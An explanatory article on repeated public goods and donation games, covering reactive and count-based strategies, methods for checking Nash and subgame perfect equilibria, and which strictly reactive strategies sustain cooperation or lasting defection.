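# Nash and subgame perfect equilibria among reactive strategies in repeated public goods games, and whether defection can persist

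## What is a repeated public goods game, and what makes a strategy reactive?

A public goods game models a group whose members each decide whether to contribute to something that benefits everyone in the group, including those who don't contribute. Economists and evolutionary biologists use it to study cooperation in groups, from villages that maintain a shared canal to governments that negotiate over emissions. In the repeated version, the same group plays round after round, so members can respond to what happened earlier. A strategy is a complete rule for how a player responds. Reactive strategies are among the simplest rules that take earlier play into account, and they usually depend only on the previous round.

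CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* gives an example in which four farmers can each pay $10 into an irrigation project. Every $10 paid raises the value of the crop on each of the four farms by $8. If two farmers pay, a third, Kim, earns $16 if she keeps her money and $14 if she pays too. She earns $2 more by not paying, however many others pay, because her own $10 brings her only $8. Yet each farmer earns $22 if all four pay and nothing if nobody pays.

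### The payoffs in one round

In the general game there are n players. Each one either contributes an amount c to a common pool, which game theorists call cooperating, or contributes nothing, which they call defecting. The pool grows by a multiplication factor r, and the players share the result equally. If x of them contribute, the pool becomes xrc, and the payoffs are

- for a contributor: xrc/n − c
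- for a defector: xrc/n

Chen, Zhou and Wang (2022), in *Evolutionary dynamics in repeated optional games*, use these payoffs for rounds in which everyone takes part. A game in which everyone must take part in every round is a compulsory game. (They also study an optional game, where a player may sit out a round for a fixed payoff.)

The factor r lies between 1 and n. Each contribution of c returns rc to the group, so the group gains because r is above 1. The contributor receives only rc/n of that return, and so loses c − rc/n because r is below n. The farmers' game has n = 4, c = 10 and r = 3.2.

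For example, with three players, c = 1 and r = 1.4, each contribution returns about 0.47 to every player, including the contributor.

| Contributors among the other two | Payoff from contributing | Payoff from defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.53 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.07 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.93 |

If all three players contribute, each gets 0.4. If all defect, each gets 0. A player does best as the lone defector, getting about 0.93 while the two contributors each get slightly less than 0. Defecting beats contributing by 0.53 whatever the other two do, so in a single round, players who care only about their own payoffs all defect.

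### Two players: the donation game

With n = 2, the public goods game becomes a donation game, the form used in most of the literature on reactive strategies. A contributor puts in c and gets rc/2 back, and the other player also gets rc/2, so contributing gives the other player rc/2 at a net cost of c − rc/2. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) defines a donation game as a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means giving the other player a benefit at a smaller cost to oneself, and defecting means doing nothing.

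Write b for the benefit and k for the cost (the usual letter is c, which here already stands for the contribution). Then

b = rc/2 and k = c − rc/2.

The condition r > 1 is the same as b > k, and r < 2 is the same as k > 0. With c = 1 and r = 1.4, the benefit b is 0.7 and the cost k is 0.3. Any result that depends on the cost-to-benefit ratio k/b can be restated in terms of the multiplication factor r, since k/b = 2/r − 1.

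Larger groups keep much of this structure. A contributor among n players bears a net cost of c − rc/n and gives rc/n to each of the others, whatever those others do. Each player's payoff is therefore the sum of the effects of individual contributions. Replying to a defector is different with more players, because nobody can withhold a contribution from one member without withholding it from all.

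### Repetition and the value of later rounds

People cooperate more when they expect to meet again. CORE Econ reports that around 20% or more of players cooperate in one-shot, two-player prisoner's dilemma experiments, and that playing repeatedly against the same opponent raises cooperation to around 50%.

In theory, repetition helps sustain cooperation only if the players don't know which round is the last. Szabó and Fáth set out the standard argument in *Evolutionary games on graphs*. In a known final round nobody can reply to a defection, so everyone defects. Nothing a player does in the round before can change that, so everyone defects there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. (They add that experimental subjects often cooperate anyway, especially early on.) Theorists therefore usually let the game go on forever or end at random.

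The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, covers both cases. It is the weight of the next round relative to this one, or the chance that there is a next round. A stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on is worth

u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …

and multiplying this sum by 1 − δ turns it into an average per round. In their simulations of groups, Pinheiro, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2014), in *Evolution of All-or-None Strategies in Repeated Public Goods Dilemmas*, set the chance of another round at 0.96, which gives 25 rounds on average.

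As δ approaches 1, players become perfectly patient, and the usual measure is the long-run average payoff, which is the limit of the average over the first T rounds as T grows. This measure is convenient, but a loss that lasts for a thousand rounds and then stops has no effect on it. The same loss does lower a discounted payoff, and some equilibrium results depend on which measure is used.

### Two meanings of "reactive"

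A strategy can use the whole history of play. Reactive strategies use only part of it, but researchers apply the term "reactive" to two different sets of rules.

In work on two players, a reactive strategy usually depends only on what the other player did in the previous round. The name used here for such a rule is strictly reactive. Two numbers describe it: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, call p reciprocity and q forgiveness. Several well-known strategies are points on this square:

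- ALLD, always defecting, is (0, 0).
- Always cooperating is (1, 1).
- Tit-for-tat, copying the other player's last move, is (1, 0).
- Generous tit-for-tat has p = 1 and q somewhere between 0 and 1, so the player lets some defections pass.

A strategy is pure if every entry is 0 or 1, and random (or stochastic) otherwise. A pure strategy also needs an opening move, since the first round has no previous round to react to, so there are eight pure strategies. The game theorist Robert Aumann studied these under the name "memory zero", according to *Reactive Strategies* (2021). In a group of more than two, a strictly reactive player responds to the others' last moves and ignores their own.

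Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2026), in *Characterisation of reactive Nash equilibria in repeated additive games*, use "reactive" in this strict sense. Kalai, Samet and Stanford (1988), in *A Note on Reactive Equilibria in the Discounted Prisoner's Dilemma*, use it a little more loosely, letting a player's move depend on any of the opponent's earlier moves but not on the player's own.

Papers on group games often use "reactive" in a different sense. Pinheiro and colleagues point out that in a group it is hard to tell whom to reciprocate, and their players use count-based strategies, which respond to the total number of contributors in the previous round, including themselves. Chen and colleagues model players the same way. In a compulsory game with n players, a pure count-based strategy has n + 2 instructions, one for the opening round and one for each possible count from 0 to n. With three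 players, there are 32 such strategies. One is all-or-none (AoN), which cooperates only if all members took the same action in the previous round. In a three-player game, AoN therefore cooperates after a count of 0 or 3 and defects after 1 or 2.

Counting oneself in looks like a technicality. With two players it is easy to see that it isn't. C stands for cooperate and D for defect:

| Strategy | After both cooperated | After only the other defected | After only oneself defected | After both defected | Strictly reactive? | Count-based? |
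|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | D | D | D | D | yes | yes |
| Always cooperate | C | C | C | C | yes | yes |
| Tit-for-tat | C | D | C | D | yes | no |
| AoN | C | D | D | C | no | yes |

The two middle columns both have one contributor, so a count-based player must do the same thing in both, while a tit-for-tat player does different things. An AoN player responds to the other player's defection differently depending on whether they themselves also defected, which a strictly reactive player cannot do.

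The two sets hardly overlap, whatever the size of the group. Suppose j of the other players contributed. The total count is j if the player defected and j + 1 if the player contributed. A strictly reactive player ignores their own move, so a rule in both sets must give the same response to counts j and j + 1. Since this holds for every j from 0 to n − 1, the response to every count is the same. After the opening move, the only rules in both sets are therefore those that ignore the past, such as ALLD. A theorem about "all reactive equilibria" in one paper may thus not apply to the tit-for-tat or AoN players in another, and several of the later results about lasting defection depend on this difference.

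Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016, *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*) used simulations to compare strictly reactive players with players who could also respond to their own last move. They found that the extra information typically helped cooperation evolve.

### What mistakes do to a reactive strategy

Most of these models allow execution errors, in which a player means to take one action but, with a small probability ε, takes another. Theorists also call this a trembling hand. Szabó and Fáth distinguish these from errors of perception, in which a player acts as intended but someone misreads the action. With two actions, a player who intends to cooperate with probability p actually cooperates with probability (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), so even a pure strategy becomes slightly random.

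Small errors can have large effects. If two players use the same strictly reactive strategy, and s is the share of rounds in which each cooperates in the long run, then s must satisfy s = ps + q(1 − s), which gives

s = q/(1 − p + q).

For tit-for-tat with errors, p is 1 − ε and q is ε, so s is one half, however small ε is. After a single slip, the two players take turns retaliating until another slip, which may lead to mutual defection. In the example with b = 0.7 and k = 0.3, their average payoff drops from 0.4 to 0.2. Generous players who mean to forgive 30% of defections and err 1% of the time recover much better, cooperating in about 97% of rounds. Three AoN players recover after one round of mutual defection. After the slip, everyone sees a count of 2 and defects, then everyone sees a count of 0 and cooperates again.

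Errors also remove the effect of opening moves on the long-run average. Without errors, two tit-for-tat players who open with the same move, whether cooperation or defection, repeat it for ever.

### Nash equilibrium and subgame perfect equilibrium

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by switching to another strategy, however complicated, while the others keep theirs. Two players might still both gain by switching together. In the equilibria discussed here, everyone usually uses the same strategy, which must then be a best response to itself.

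In repeated games, the definition of Nash equilibrium tests strategies only along the path that play actually takes, so a threat can sustain an equilibrium even if carrying it out would be against the interest of the player who makes it. Reinhard Selten introduced subgame perfect equilibrium in 1965 to exclude such cases. It requires the strategies to remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those that would never occur if all players followed their strategies.

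When two players make no errors, a tit-for-tat player copies the other's previous move. Each contribution therefore lowers the other player's payoff by k = 0.3 now and raises it by b = 0.7 in the next round, which is worth 0.7δ today. If δ is above 3/7 (about 0.43), the gain exceeds the loss, so no sequence of moves earns more than contributing in every round. Two tit-for-tat players who start by cooperating are then in Nash equilibrium.

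Suppose one of the players, Ann, defects once against Bob. Tit-for-tat then requires Bob to defect in the next round and Ann to cooperate, since Bob's last move was cooperation. They swap moves every round after that, forever. Bob's payoffs are 0.7, −0.3, 0.7, −0.3 and so on, which at δ = 0.9 add up to about 2.26. If Bob instead ignores the defection and cooperates, both of them cooperate from then on, and he gets 0.4 a round, for a total of 4. Bob therefore does better not to punish Ann, because the same patience that makes the threat of punishment effective also makes carrying it out unprofitable.

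Below 3/7, the players are too impatient for tit-for-tat to be a Nash equilibrium, which leaves only one value of δ at which it is subgame perfect. In the university course notes *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, which use different payoffs, that value is 1/2. Kalai and colleagues proved that in any prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat is subgame perfect only if the payoffs match the discount factor exactly, which they call accidental.

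Reactive strategies have trouble being subgame perfect largely because they ignore a player's own past moves. The course notes illustrate this with grim trigger, a strategy with a longer memory, in which a player cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Suppose Ann defects once. Bob will defect from the next round on. But he has not defected yet, so the strategy still requires Ann to cooperate in that round, even though she can foresee his defection and would do better to defect too. If a defection by either player triggers permanent defection by both, this problem disappears, and with the payoffs in the notes the strategy is subgame perfect for every δ of at least 1/2.

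ALLD involves no threats. After any history, if all the others defect in every round whatever happens, a player who contributes loses c − rc/n in that round and changes nothing in later ones. Universal defection is therefore a subgame perfect equilibrium of the compulsory game for every discount factor. But a Nash equilibrium permits ties, and a tit-for-tat player who opens with defection earns as much among defectors as they do, so the equilibrium condition does not exclude such a player. Evolutionary stability is a stricter test. The argument also uses the payoffs of one contribution rule, so it does not settle whether universal defection can still be an equilibrium under other rules, or whether it would last there once players began to copy whoever earned more.

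## How can one check that a strategy is an equilibrium when there are infinitely many ways to deviate?

One profitable deviation is enough to show that a strategy is not an equilibrium. Showing that it is one requires ruling out every profitable deviation, and a player could deviate after any history, for any number of rounds and by any rule. Two methods reduce this to a short list of comparisons. When players discount the future, testing single-round deviations after every history is enough to establish subgame perfection. For Nash equilibrium, several theorems identify small sets of strategies that always contain a best reply.

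### Deviations that last one round

By the one-shot deviation principle, it is enough to check deviations in which a player departs from the strategy in one round and follows it again from then on. If no such deviation raises the player's payoff after any history, no deviation of any kind does, so the strategy is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Chen and colleagues rely on the principle in their proofs and cite a 1965 paper by the mathematician David Blackwell for it.

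The proof supposes that a complicated deviation gains some amount g. Discounting makes distant rounds nearly worthless. In the donation game with b = 0.7 and k = 0.3, a player's payoff in any round lies between −0.3 and 0.7. At δ = 0.9, the rounds after round 100 can therefore add at most 0.9¹⁰⁰/(1 − 0.9), or about 0.0003, to the gain. So the player can return to the original strategy after some finite number of rounds and still keep most of g.

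The shortened deviation has a last round in which it departs from the original strategy. From that round on, it is a one-round departure, which by assumption never raises the player's payoff, so the player loses nothing by dropping it. The previous departure is then the last one, and the player can drop it for the same reason, and so on until none remain. The player is now following the original strategy in every round and should still have most of g. But following the original strategy gains nothing, so g cannot have been positive.

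The test has to cover every history, including those that would never occur if all players followed the strategy. A first defection might be unprofitable by itself but profitable when followed by a second one during the punishment, and only a check made during the punishment would reveal this.

### One state for each action

With two actions, the principle leaves one deviation to test after each history, but there are still infinitely many histories. For count-based strategies, Chen and colleagues deal with this by treating a pure strategy as a finite automaton, which has a few states and a rule for moving between them. The automaton needs only one state per action. In a compulsory game, a player in state C contributes and a player in state D does not, and the latest count determines the next state. For an all-or-none (AoN) player in a group of three, counts of 0 and 3 lead to state C, and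 counts of 1 and 2 lead to state D.

All members see the same count, including a member who has just deviated. If they share a strategy, they therefore always move to the same state. Whatever happened earlier, the whole group is now in C or the whole group is in D, and each player has one alternative action. That leaves two comparisons. (An optional game has three states with two alternatives in each, which makes six.)

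Here are the two comparisons for three AoN players with c = 1 and r = 1.4:

- **State C.** A player who contributes gets 0.4 now and in every later round. A player who defects gets 0.93 now and leaves a count of 2, so everyone defects in the next round and gets 0, after which cooperation resumes. The deviation gains 0.53 now and costs 0.4 one round later, so it pays for every δ.
- **State D.** If everyone defects, each gets 0 and the group cooperates from the next round on. A player who contributes instead loses 0.53 and leaves a count of 1, which keeps the group in state D for another round. This deviation never pays.

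AoN fails because a player gains by defecting in state C. A higher r would reduce the immediate gain from defecting and increase the loss from the missed round of cooperation.

A lone deviator can only change a count of n to n − 1, or a count of 0 to 1. A strategy's instructions for the counts in between don't affect either comparison. In a group of ten, those are the counts from 2 to 8, so for each choice of the other instructions there are 128 strategies, which either all pass or all fail.

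### Tit-for-tat, checked in full

Two tit-for-tat players can be in different states. If only Ann defects, she has seen Bob contribute and he has seen her defect, so in the next round she contributes and he defects. But each player's next move depends only on the previous round, which has four possible outcomes. Four comparisons are therefore enough to check whether Ann can gain by deviating, and the same four apply to Bob.

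Take the two-player game with c = 1 and r = 1.6, which is a donation game with b = 0.8 and k = 0.2. When both players follow tit-for-tat, play takes one of four courses from any point on. Ann's total payoffs are

- both contribute forever: (b − k)/(1 − δ)
- they alternate, and Ann defects first: (b − δk)/(1 − δ²)
- they alternate, and Ann contributes first: (δb − k)/(1 − δ²)
- both defect forever: 0

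If Ann departs from tit-for-tat for one round, she moves the pair from one of these courses to another.

| Last round | Ann's move under tit-for-tat | What follows | What follows if she does the opposite | She has no reason to depart if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both contributed | Contribute | Both contribute forever | They alternate, Ann defects first | δ ≥ k/b |
| Only Ann contributed | Defect | They alternate, Ann defects first | Both contribute forever | δ ≤ k/b |
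| Only Bob contributed | Contribute | They alternate, Ann contributes first | Both defect forever | δ ≥ k/b |
| Neither contributed | Defect | Both defect forever | They alternate, Ann contributes first | δ ≤ k/b |

Multiplying both payoffs in the top row by 1 − δ² shows that Ann has no reason to deviate if (b − k)(1 + δ) ≥ b − δk, which simplifies to δb ≥ k. The second row compares the same two payoffs in reverse, so the condition becomes δb ≤ k. The last two rows compare δb − k with 0.

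All four conditions hold only if δ equals k/b, which here is 0.25. Above that value, Ann does better to leave a defection unpunished, as in the earlier example with b = 0.7 and k = 0.3. Below it, she is willing to punish, but she also prefers to defect first. At δ = 0.1, for instance, defecting first earns her about 0.79, while cooperating earns her about 0.67.

At δ = 0.25, a benefit of b in the next round exactly offsets a cost of k now, and Kalai and colleagues point out that every sequence of moves is then a best response to tit-for-tat. This makes tit-for-tat an equalizer, a strategy against which all strategies earn the same.

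### Why the coincidence is hard to avoid

For the general prisoner's dilemma, Kalai and colleagues used a different argument, which they call subgame parity. Suppose two histories leave Bob with the same strategy for the rest of the game. In a subgame perfect equilibrium, Ann must then earn the same after both. Otherwise, after the history that earns her less, she could do better by playing as she would after the other. If both play tit-for-tat, Bob looks only at Ann's last move, so he continues in the same way whether both of them cooperated or only Ann did. Ann must therefore earn the same from mutual cooperation as from an alternation in which she defects first.

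Scale the payoffs so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0. Let T be the payoff of a lone defector and S that of a lone cooperator. Parity then requires

1/(1 − δ) = (T + δS)/(1 − δ²) and 0 = (S + δT)/(1 − δ²),

and the only solution is T = 1/(1 − δ) and S = −δ/(1 − δ).

These two payoffs always add up to 1, which is true only of rescaled donation games. In any other prisoner's dilemma, no discount factor makes tit-for-tat subgame perfect. One example is the game in Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments, where tit-for-tat was very successful. The game's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 become T = 2 and S = −0.5 after scaling, which add up to 1.5.

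Kalai and colleagues then showed that other pure reactive strategies have the same weakness. Suppose Bob uses any pure strategy that ignores his own past moves, and Ann uses any pure strategy. If the pair is subgame perfect throughout some interval of Ann's discount factor, however short, then both players defect in every round.

To see why, take two histories that differ only in Bob's moves. Bob's strategy ignores his own past moves, so it is the same from here on after both histories, and by parity Ann's total payoff is the same too. This holds for every δ in the interval, and two discounted sums can agree over a whole interval only if they agree term by term. Ann therefore gets the same payoff in each later round. In a prisoner's dilemma the four outcomes of a round give her four different payoffs, so the later moves must also be the same, and so must Bob's later payoffs. Since Bob's current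 move cannot change his later payoffs, he should defect in every round, and Ann's best reply is to do the same.

Kalai and colleagues concluded that this sensitivity appears to "rule them out as reasonable solutions" to the discounted prisoner's dilemma. They contrast this result with Aumann's earlier analysis without discounting, which singled out tit-for-tat and therefore cooperation in every round.

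Their objection is serious, since real players don't know their discount factor exactly. But it applies to subgame perfection, and two cooperative tit-for-tat players are still in Nash equilibrium for every δ of at least k/b. It also doesn't apply to count-based players, who take their own last move into account. For any δ above k/b, players who randomise can choose a suitable probability of forgiving, but they too have to get it exactly right.

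### When payoffs are long-run averages

Much of the work on how strategies evolve uses undiscounted average payoffs. The one-shot test can be misleading in this setting, because a deviation that changes only a few rounds does not change the average.

Consider two players who always contribute. If one of them defects once, that player saves k in that round, but the average payoff stays at b − k. No one-round deviation raises the average after any history, so the strategy passes the test. Yet a player who defects in every round raises their average to b. The three AoN players with r = 1.4 are a less obvious example. One defection leaves the average at 0.4, but a player who defects in every round faces two contributors every other round and averages 0.47.

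The proof of the principle fails at its first step when payoffs are long-run averages, because a player who stops deviating after a million rounds loses the entire gain. With discounting, the player would keep nearly all of it.

Chen and colleagues avoid the problem by making each comparison at a δ below 1 and then letting δ approach 1. For the AoN players, the gain is 0.53 and the loss is 0.4δ, so the gain is still larger as δ approaches 1. The alternative is to test for Nash equilibrium directly by comparing whole strategies.

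### Where to look for a best reply

To check that a strategy is a Nash equilibrium, one has to find the highest payoff that any strategy could earn against the other players. Levínský, Neyman and Zelený showed in *Should I Remember More Than You?* that one only has to search strategies that use the same information as theirs.

Once the others' strategies are fixed, choosing a reply is a planning problem for one person, called a Markov decision process. The state is whatever the others take into account, such as the moves in the last round. The state and the deviator's action determine the payoff and the probability of each next state. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that when there are finitely many states and actions, some optimal plan depends only on the current state and involves no randomising. So if the others use only the last m rounds, some pure strategy that also uses only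 the last m rounds is a best reply. This is true for every discount factor and for long-run averages. It also holds in larger groups, because one can treat all the others as a single player with many possible actions.

The result holds only if what the others keep track of after a round is determined by what they kept track of before it and what happened in that round. Levínský and colleagues give an example where this condition fails. An opponent rewards the deviator in round 2 for playing action 1 in round 1, and in round 4 for playing action 2 in round 3. The opponent sorts histories into two classes, and the histories before rounds 1 and 3 fall into the same class. A deviator who uses only these classes must behave the same way in both rounds and cannot be sure of both rewards, while one who counts the rounds gets both. Strategies based on a fixed number of recent rounds always meet the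 condition.

The game must also have no known end. Lin, Tang and colleagues found that in finitely repeated games, the best response to a fixed-memory strategy may not be a fixed-memory strategy. For example, the best reply to tit-for-tat in a donation game without discounting is to contribute until the last round and then defect, which requires the player to count rounds.

The less information the other players use, the fewer replies one has to test. LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, showed that a count-based strategy has a count-based best reply. They also showed that if an opponent is strictly reactive, considering only the deviator's last move, some best reply depends only on that move too. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory*, proved that if the opponent remembers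 several of the deviator's moves, some best reply depends only on those moves. This leaves 16 pure replies to test if the opponent remembers two moves, and 256 if three.

This last simplification applies to two-player games. In a larger group, strictly reactive players respond to one another as well as to the deviator, so the deviator may also need to know what the others did.

In additive two-player games the list is shorter still. A game is additive if each player's payoff is the sum of one part that depends on their own action and another that depends on the other player's, as in the donation game. Let the opponent cooperate with probability p after a contribution and q after a defection. If the deviator contributes in a share x of all rounds, the opponent contributes in a share xp + (1 − x)q, and the deviator's average payoff is

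b[xp + (1 − x)q] − kx.

This is a straight line in x, so its highest point is at x = 0 or x = 1, and no strategy earns more than the better of always defecting and always contributing. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, proved a more general version for long-run average payoffs. In an additive game, if the opponent remembers the deviator's last m moves, the deviator has a best reply that uses only their own last m − 1 moves.

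In games that aren't additive, a player's average payoff also depends on which moves coincide. A player who alternates between cooperating and defecting against tit-for-tat is the lone defector in one round and the lone cooperator in the next. The average of those two payoffs need not equal the average of the payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection.

The table shows how many pure replies remain when the others remember one round, leaving aside different opening moves.

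| The others' strategy | Some best reply depends only on | Pure replies to test |
|---|---|---|
| Any one-round memory, two players | Both players' last moves | 16 |
| Count-based, n players | The last count | 2ⁿ⁺¹ |
| Strictly reactive, two players | The deviator's own last move | 4 |
| Strictly reactive, two players, additive game | Nothing | 2 |

When b = 0.8 and k = 0.2, always contributing against a generous tit-for-tat player who forgives half of all defections earns 0.6 a round, while always defecting earns 0.4. Two such generous players who open with cooperation earn 0.6 each, so they are in Nash equilibrium. If they forgave 80% of defections instead, always defecting would earn 0.64 and they would no longer be in equilibrium.

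Testing a strategy that reacts only to the opponent's moves against others of the same kind can miss a profitable deviation. LaPorte and colleagues give an example in a donation game with benefit b = 3 and cost k = 1. A player looks at the other's last two moves, cooperates for certain if both were contributions, cooperates with probability 0.85 if one was, and defects if neither was. Two such players earn 2 a round, and no strategy based only on the opponent's last two moves earns more against them. But a player who alternates between contributing and defecting receives the benefit 85% of the time and pays the cost half the time, earning 2.05 a round. A simulation that left out alternating players might well settle on the original strategy as a stable outcome. In a donation game this can't happen with one round of memory, since always contributing and always defecting are strictly reactive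 strategies.

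## Which strictly reactive strategies are equilibria, and which of them defect?

In a two-player public goods game, the strictly reactive strategies that are Nash equilibria fall into three families. If both players use the same defecting equilibrium strategy, they end up contributing nothing, and if both use the same cooperative one, they end up contributing in every round. The third family is the equalizers, against which every opponent earns the same. *Reactive Strategies* credits Karl Sigmund and Martin Nowak with introducing reactive strategies and, in 1990, working out all the symmetric equilibria of this kind for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Lesigang and colleagues extended the classification in 2026 to additive two-player games with any finite number of actions. Both results concern long-run average payoffs.

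### Playing against a copy of oneself

In the earlier game with r = 1.6, b is 0.8 and k is 0.2. Suppose Ann and Bob both contribute with probability 0.9 after the other contributed and 0.3 after the other defected. A player who always contributes against Bob earns 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.52 a round, and one who always defects against him earns 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24.

When Ann uses the same strategy as Bob, she contributes in 75% of rounds in the long run. Her average payoff is then

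0.75 × 0.52 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.45.

Her payoff is the average of what she would earn by always contributing and by always defecting, weighted by the share of rounds in which she does each. Since 0.52 is more than 0.45, she would do better to contribute in every round, so the strategy is not an equilibrium.

With two actions, this follows from the straight-line payoff formula for additive games given earlier. Lesigang and colleagues prove it for any number of actions. Ann could replace her strategy, however complicated, with one that ignores the past and takes each action as often as before, and neither player's payoff would change. Her payoff is then the average of what she would earn by always taking each action, weighted by how often she takes it.

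An average can equal the largest of the numbers in it only if the smaller ones have no weight. So a strategy is a best reply to itself exactly when every action that the players keep using is one of the best to take in every round. Formally, a strictly reactive strategy is a Nash equilibrium if and only if there is a non-empty set S of actions that meets four conditions:

1. After the other player takes an action in S, the player takes only actions in S.
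2. If the opening moves affect the long run, the players open in such a way that they end up using only actions in S.
3. A player who always takes one action in S earns the same whichever action it is.
4. A player who always takes an action outside S earns no more than that.

Lesigang and colleagues call this an S-supporting equilibrium. If several sets meet the conditions, they take the smallest, so that each equilibrium belongs to only one set. An opponent who plays only actions in S always gets the best available payoff, regardless of the order or proportions in which they play them.

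Two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if they open with cooperation, but not if they open with defection. When both open with defection, they earn nothing, while a player who always contributed against one of them would earn 0.6 per round from the second round on.

The theorem removes the need to calculate how often the players take each action. That calculation gets harder as the number of actions grows, whereas the four conditions involve only linear equations and inequalities.

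### The three families in the donation game

With two actions, S can contain only defection, only cooperation, or both. Against a player with strategy (p, q), always cooperating earns bp − k and always defecting earns bq.

If S contains only defection, condition 1 means the player never contributes after a defection, so q = 0. Condition 4 then becomes bp − k ≤ 0, or p ≤ k/b. If S contains only cooperation, then p = 1 and bq ≤ b − k, so q ≤ 1 − k/b. If S contains both, condition 3 gives bp − k = bq, or p − q = k/b.

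| Family | Condition | With r = 1.6 | Payoff per round against a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defecting | q = 0 and p ≤ k/b | q = 0 and p ≤ 0.25 | 0 |
| Cooperative | p = 1 and q ≤ 1 − k/b | p = 1 and q ≤ 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Equalizer | p − q = k/b | p − q = 0.25 | 0.8q |

(Tit-for-tat, as just described, also needs to open with cooperation. Otherwise the opening moves make no difference to these long-run payoffs.)

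The difference p − q measures how strongly a player responds to the other's last move. Contributing against such a player lowers one's own payoff by k and raises the chance that they contribute in return by p − q, which is worth b(p − q). The loss and the gain are equal if that player is an equalizer.

The defecting family includes ALLD and also strategies that sometimes reward a contribution. With r = 1.6, Bob could contribute in response to a fifth of Ann's contributions and still be in a defecting equilibrium. Each of her contributions would cost her 0.2, while Bob's responses would return 0.16 on average. His willingness to reciprocate would go unseen, because once two such players stop contributing, they never start again.

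As r rises towards 2, k/b falls towards 0. At r = 1.4 a defecting player can reciprocate up to 43% of contributions, and at r = 1.9 only about 5%. The family shrinks towards ALLD, which stays in it for every r below 2. Meanwhile, cooperative players can be more forgiving, since even a small threat makes contributing worthwhile.

LaPorte and Nowak (2023), in *A geometric process of evolutionary game dynamics*, arrive at the same families by asking when a newcomer earns more than the residents in a population where everyone uses (p, q). Let s be the share of rounds in which the residents' strategy contributes against itself, and s′ the same share for the newcomer's strategy. They show that the newcomer earns more exactly when

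(p − q − k/b)(s′ − s) > 0.

If p − q is below k/b, any less cooperative newcomer gains, so the residents are safe only if no strategy is less cooperative than theirs. This requires s = 0, and hence q = 0. If p − q is above k/b, more cooperative newcomers gain unless the residents already contribute in every round, which requires p = 1. If p − q equals k/b, no newcomer gains.

Glynatsi and colleagues call strategies in the cooperative family "partners". Donahue, Hauser and colleagues (2020) use the same name in *Evolving cooperation in multichannel games*, and call equilibria with mutual defection "defectors". Donahue and colleagues point out that the limit on q protects a partner even against more complicated strategies.

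Two players can also be in equilibrium with different equalizers, and one may then earn much more than the other. Suppose r = 1.6, Ann uses (0.95, 0.7) and Bob uses (0.35, 0.1). Each player's payoff is b times the other's q, so Ann earns 0.08 a round and Bob earns 0.56. Ann cannot raise her payoff by changing her strategy, because Bob's strategy fixes it at 0.08. *Reactive Strategies* includes such pairs, but the symmetric families do not.

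In the square of all (p, q), each of the three families is a line segment. A strategy picked at random therefore has zero probability of lying exactly on any of them, though it may be close to one.

### Three actions, and two games at once

In many groups, members can also make a smaller contribution. Lesigang and colleagues study a donation game with such a middle option, which they call moderation (M). In one version, full cooperation (C) costs the player 1 and gives the other player 3, while moderation costs 0.5 and gives 2. Defection (D) costs nothing and gives nothing.

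A set of three actions has seven non-empty subsets, so there are seven possible classes of equilibrium. E(C) is the average benefit that a player gives in the round after the other cooperated fully, and E(M) and E(D) are the averages after the other moderated or defected, respectively. Always cooperating against this player earns E(C) − 1, always moderating earns E(M) − 0.5, and always defecting earns E(D).

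| Actions in S | Reply to an action in S | Remaining conditions |
|---|---|---|
| C | C | E(M) ≤ 2.5 and E(D) ≤ 2 |
| M | M | E(C) ≤ 2.5 and E(D) ≤ 1.5 |
| D | D | E(C) ≤ 1 and E(M) ≤ 0.5 |
| C, M | C or M | E(C) − 1 = E(M) − 0.5 ≥ E(D) |
| C, D | C or D | E(C) − 1 = E(D) ≥ E(M) − 0.5 |
| M, D | M or D | E(M) − 0.5 = E(D) ≥ E(C) − 1 |
| C, M, D | Any | E(C) − 1 = E(M) − 0.5 = E(D) |

Only the class with S = {D} produces defection in every round. Its players may answer full cooperation with moderation up to half the time, because even at half the average return is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which just covers the cost of cooperating. In three other classes, players keep defecting in some rounds but not all.

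The middle option may also create an equilibrium in which both players earn less than they would by cooperating fully. If two players always answer moderation with moderation, each earns 1.5 a round instead of 2. If Ann started cooperating fully, she would gain only if Bob gave her more than 2.5 on average in return.

The same conditions cover costly punishment, because nothing in the proof depends on the benefit being positive. Suppose the third action costs the player 0.5 and takes 2 from the other. Constant mutual punishment cannot be an equilibrium, because it gives each player −2.5 a round, while a player who defected instead would lose at most 2. Punishment does make cooperation easier to sustain. Without it, a cooperative player can forgive at most two thirds of defections, since 3 × 2/3 = 2. A player who punishes every defection they don't forgive can forgive up to 80%, since 3 ×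 0.8 − 2 × 0.2 = 2. Universal defection is an equilibrium with or without punishment.

Adding a second game has a similar effect. Two people who play two donation games side by side have four actions in each round, since they can contribute in both games, in either one, or in neither. Their payoffs are still additive. Donahue and colleagues consider benefits of 5 and 3, with a cost of 1 in each game. Cooperative players who treat the games separately can forgive up to 80% of defections in the more valuable game and 67% in the other. If they instead respond to what happened in both games, the limits only have to hold on average, weighted by the benefits. After the other player defects in both games, the condition is

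(5/8) × (forgiveness in game 1) + (3/8) × (forgiveness in game 2) ≤ 0.75.

A player could then always forgive in the less valuable game, as long as they forgave no more than 60% of the time in the more valuable one.

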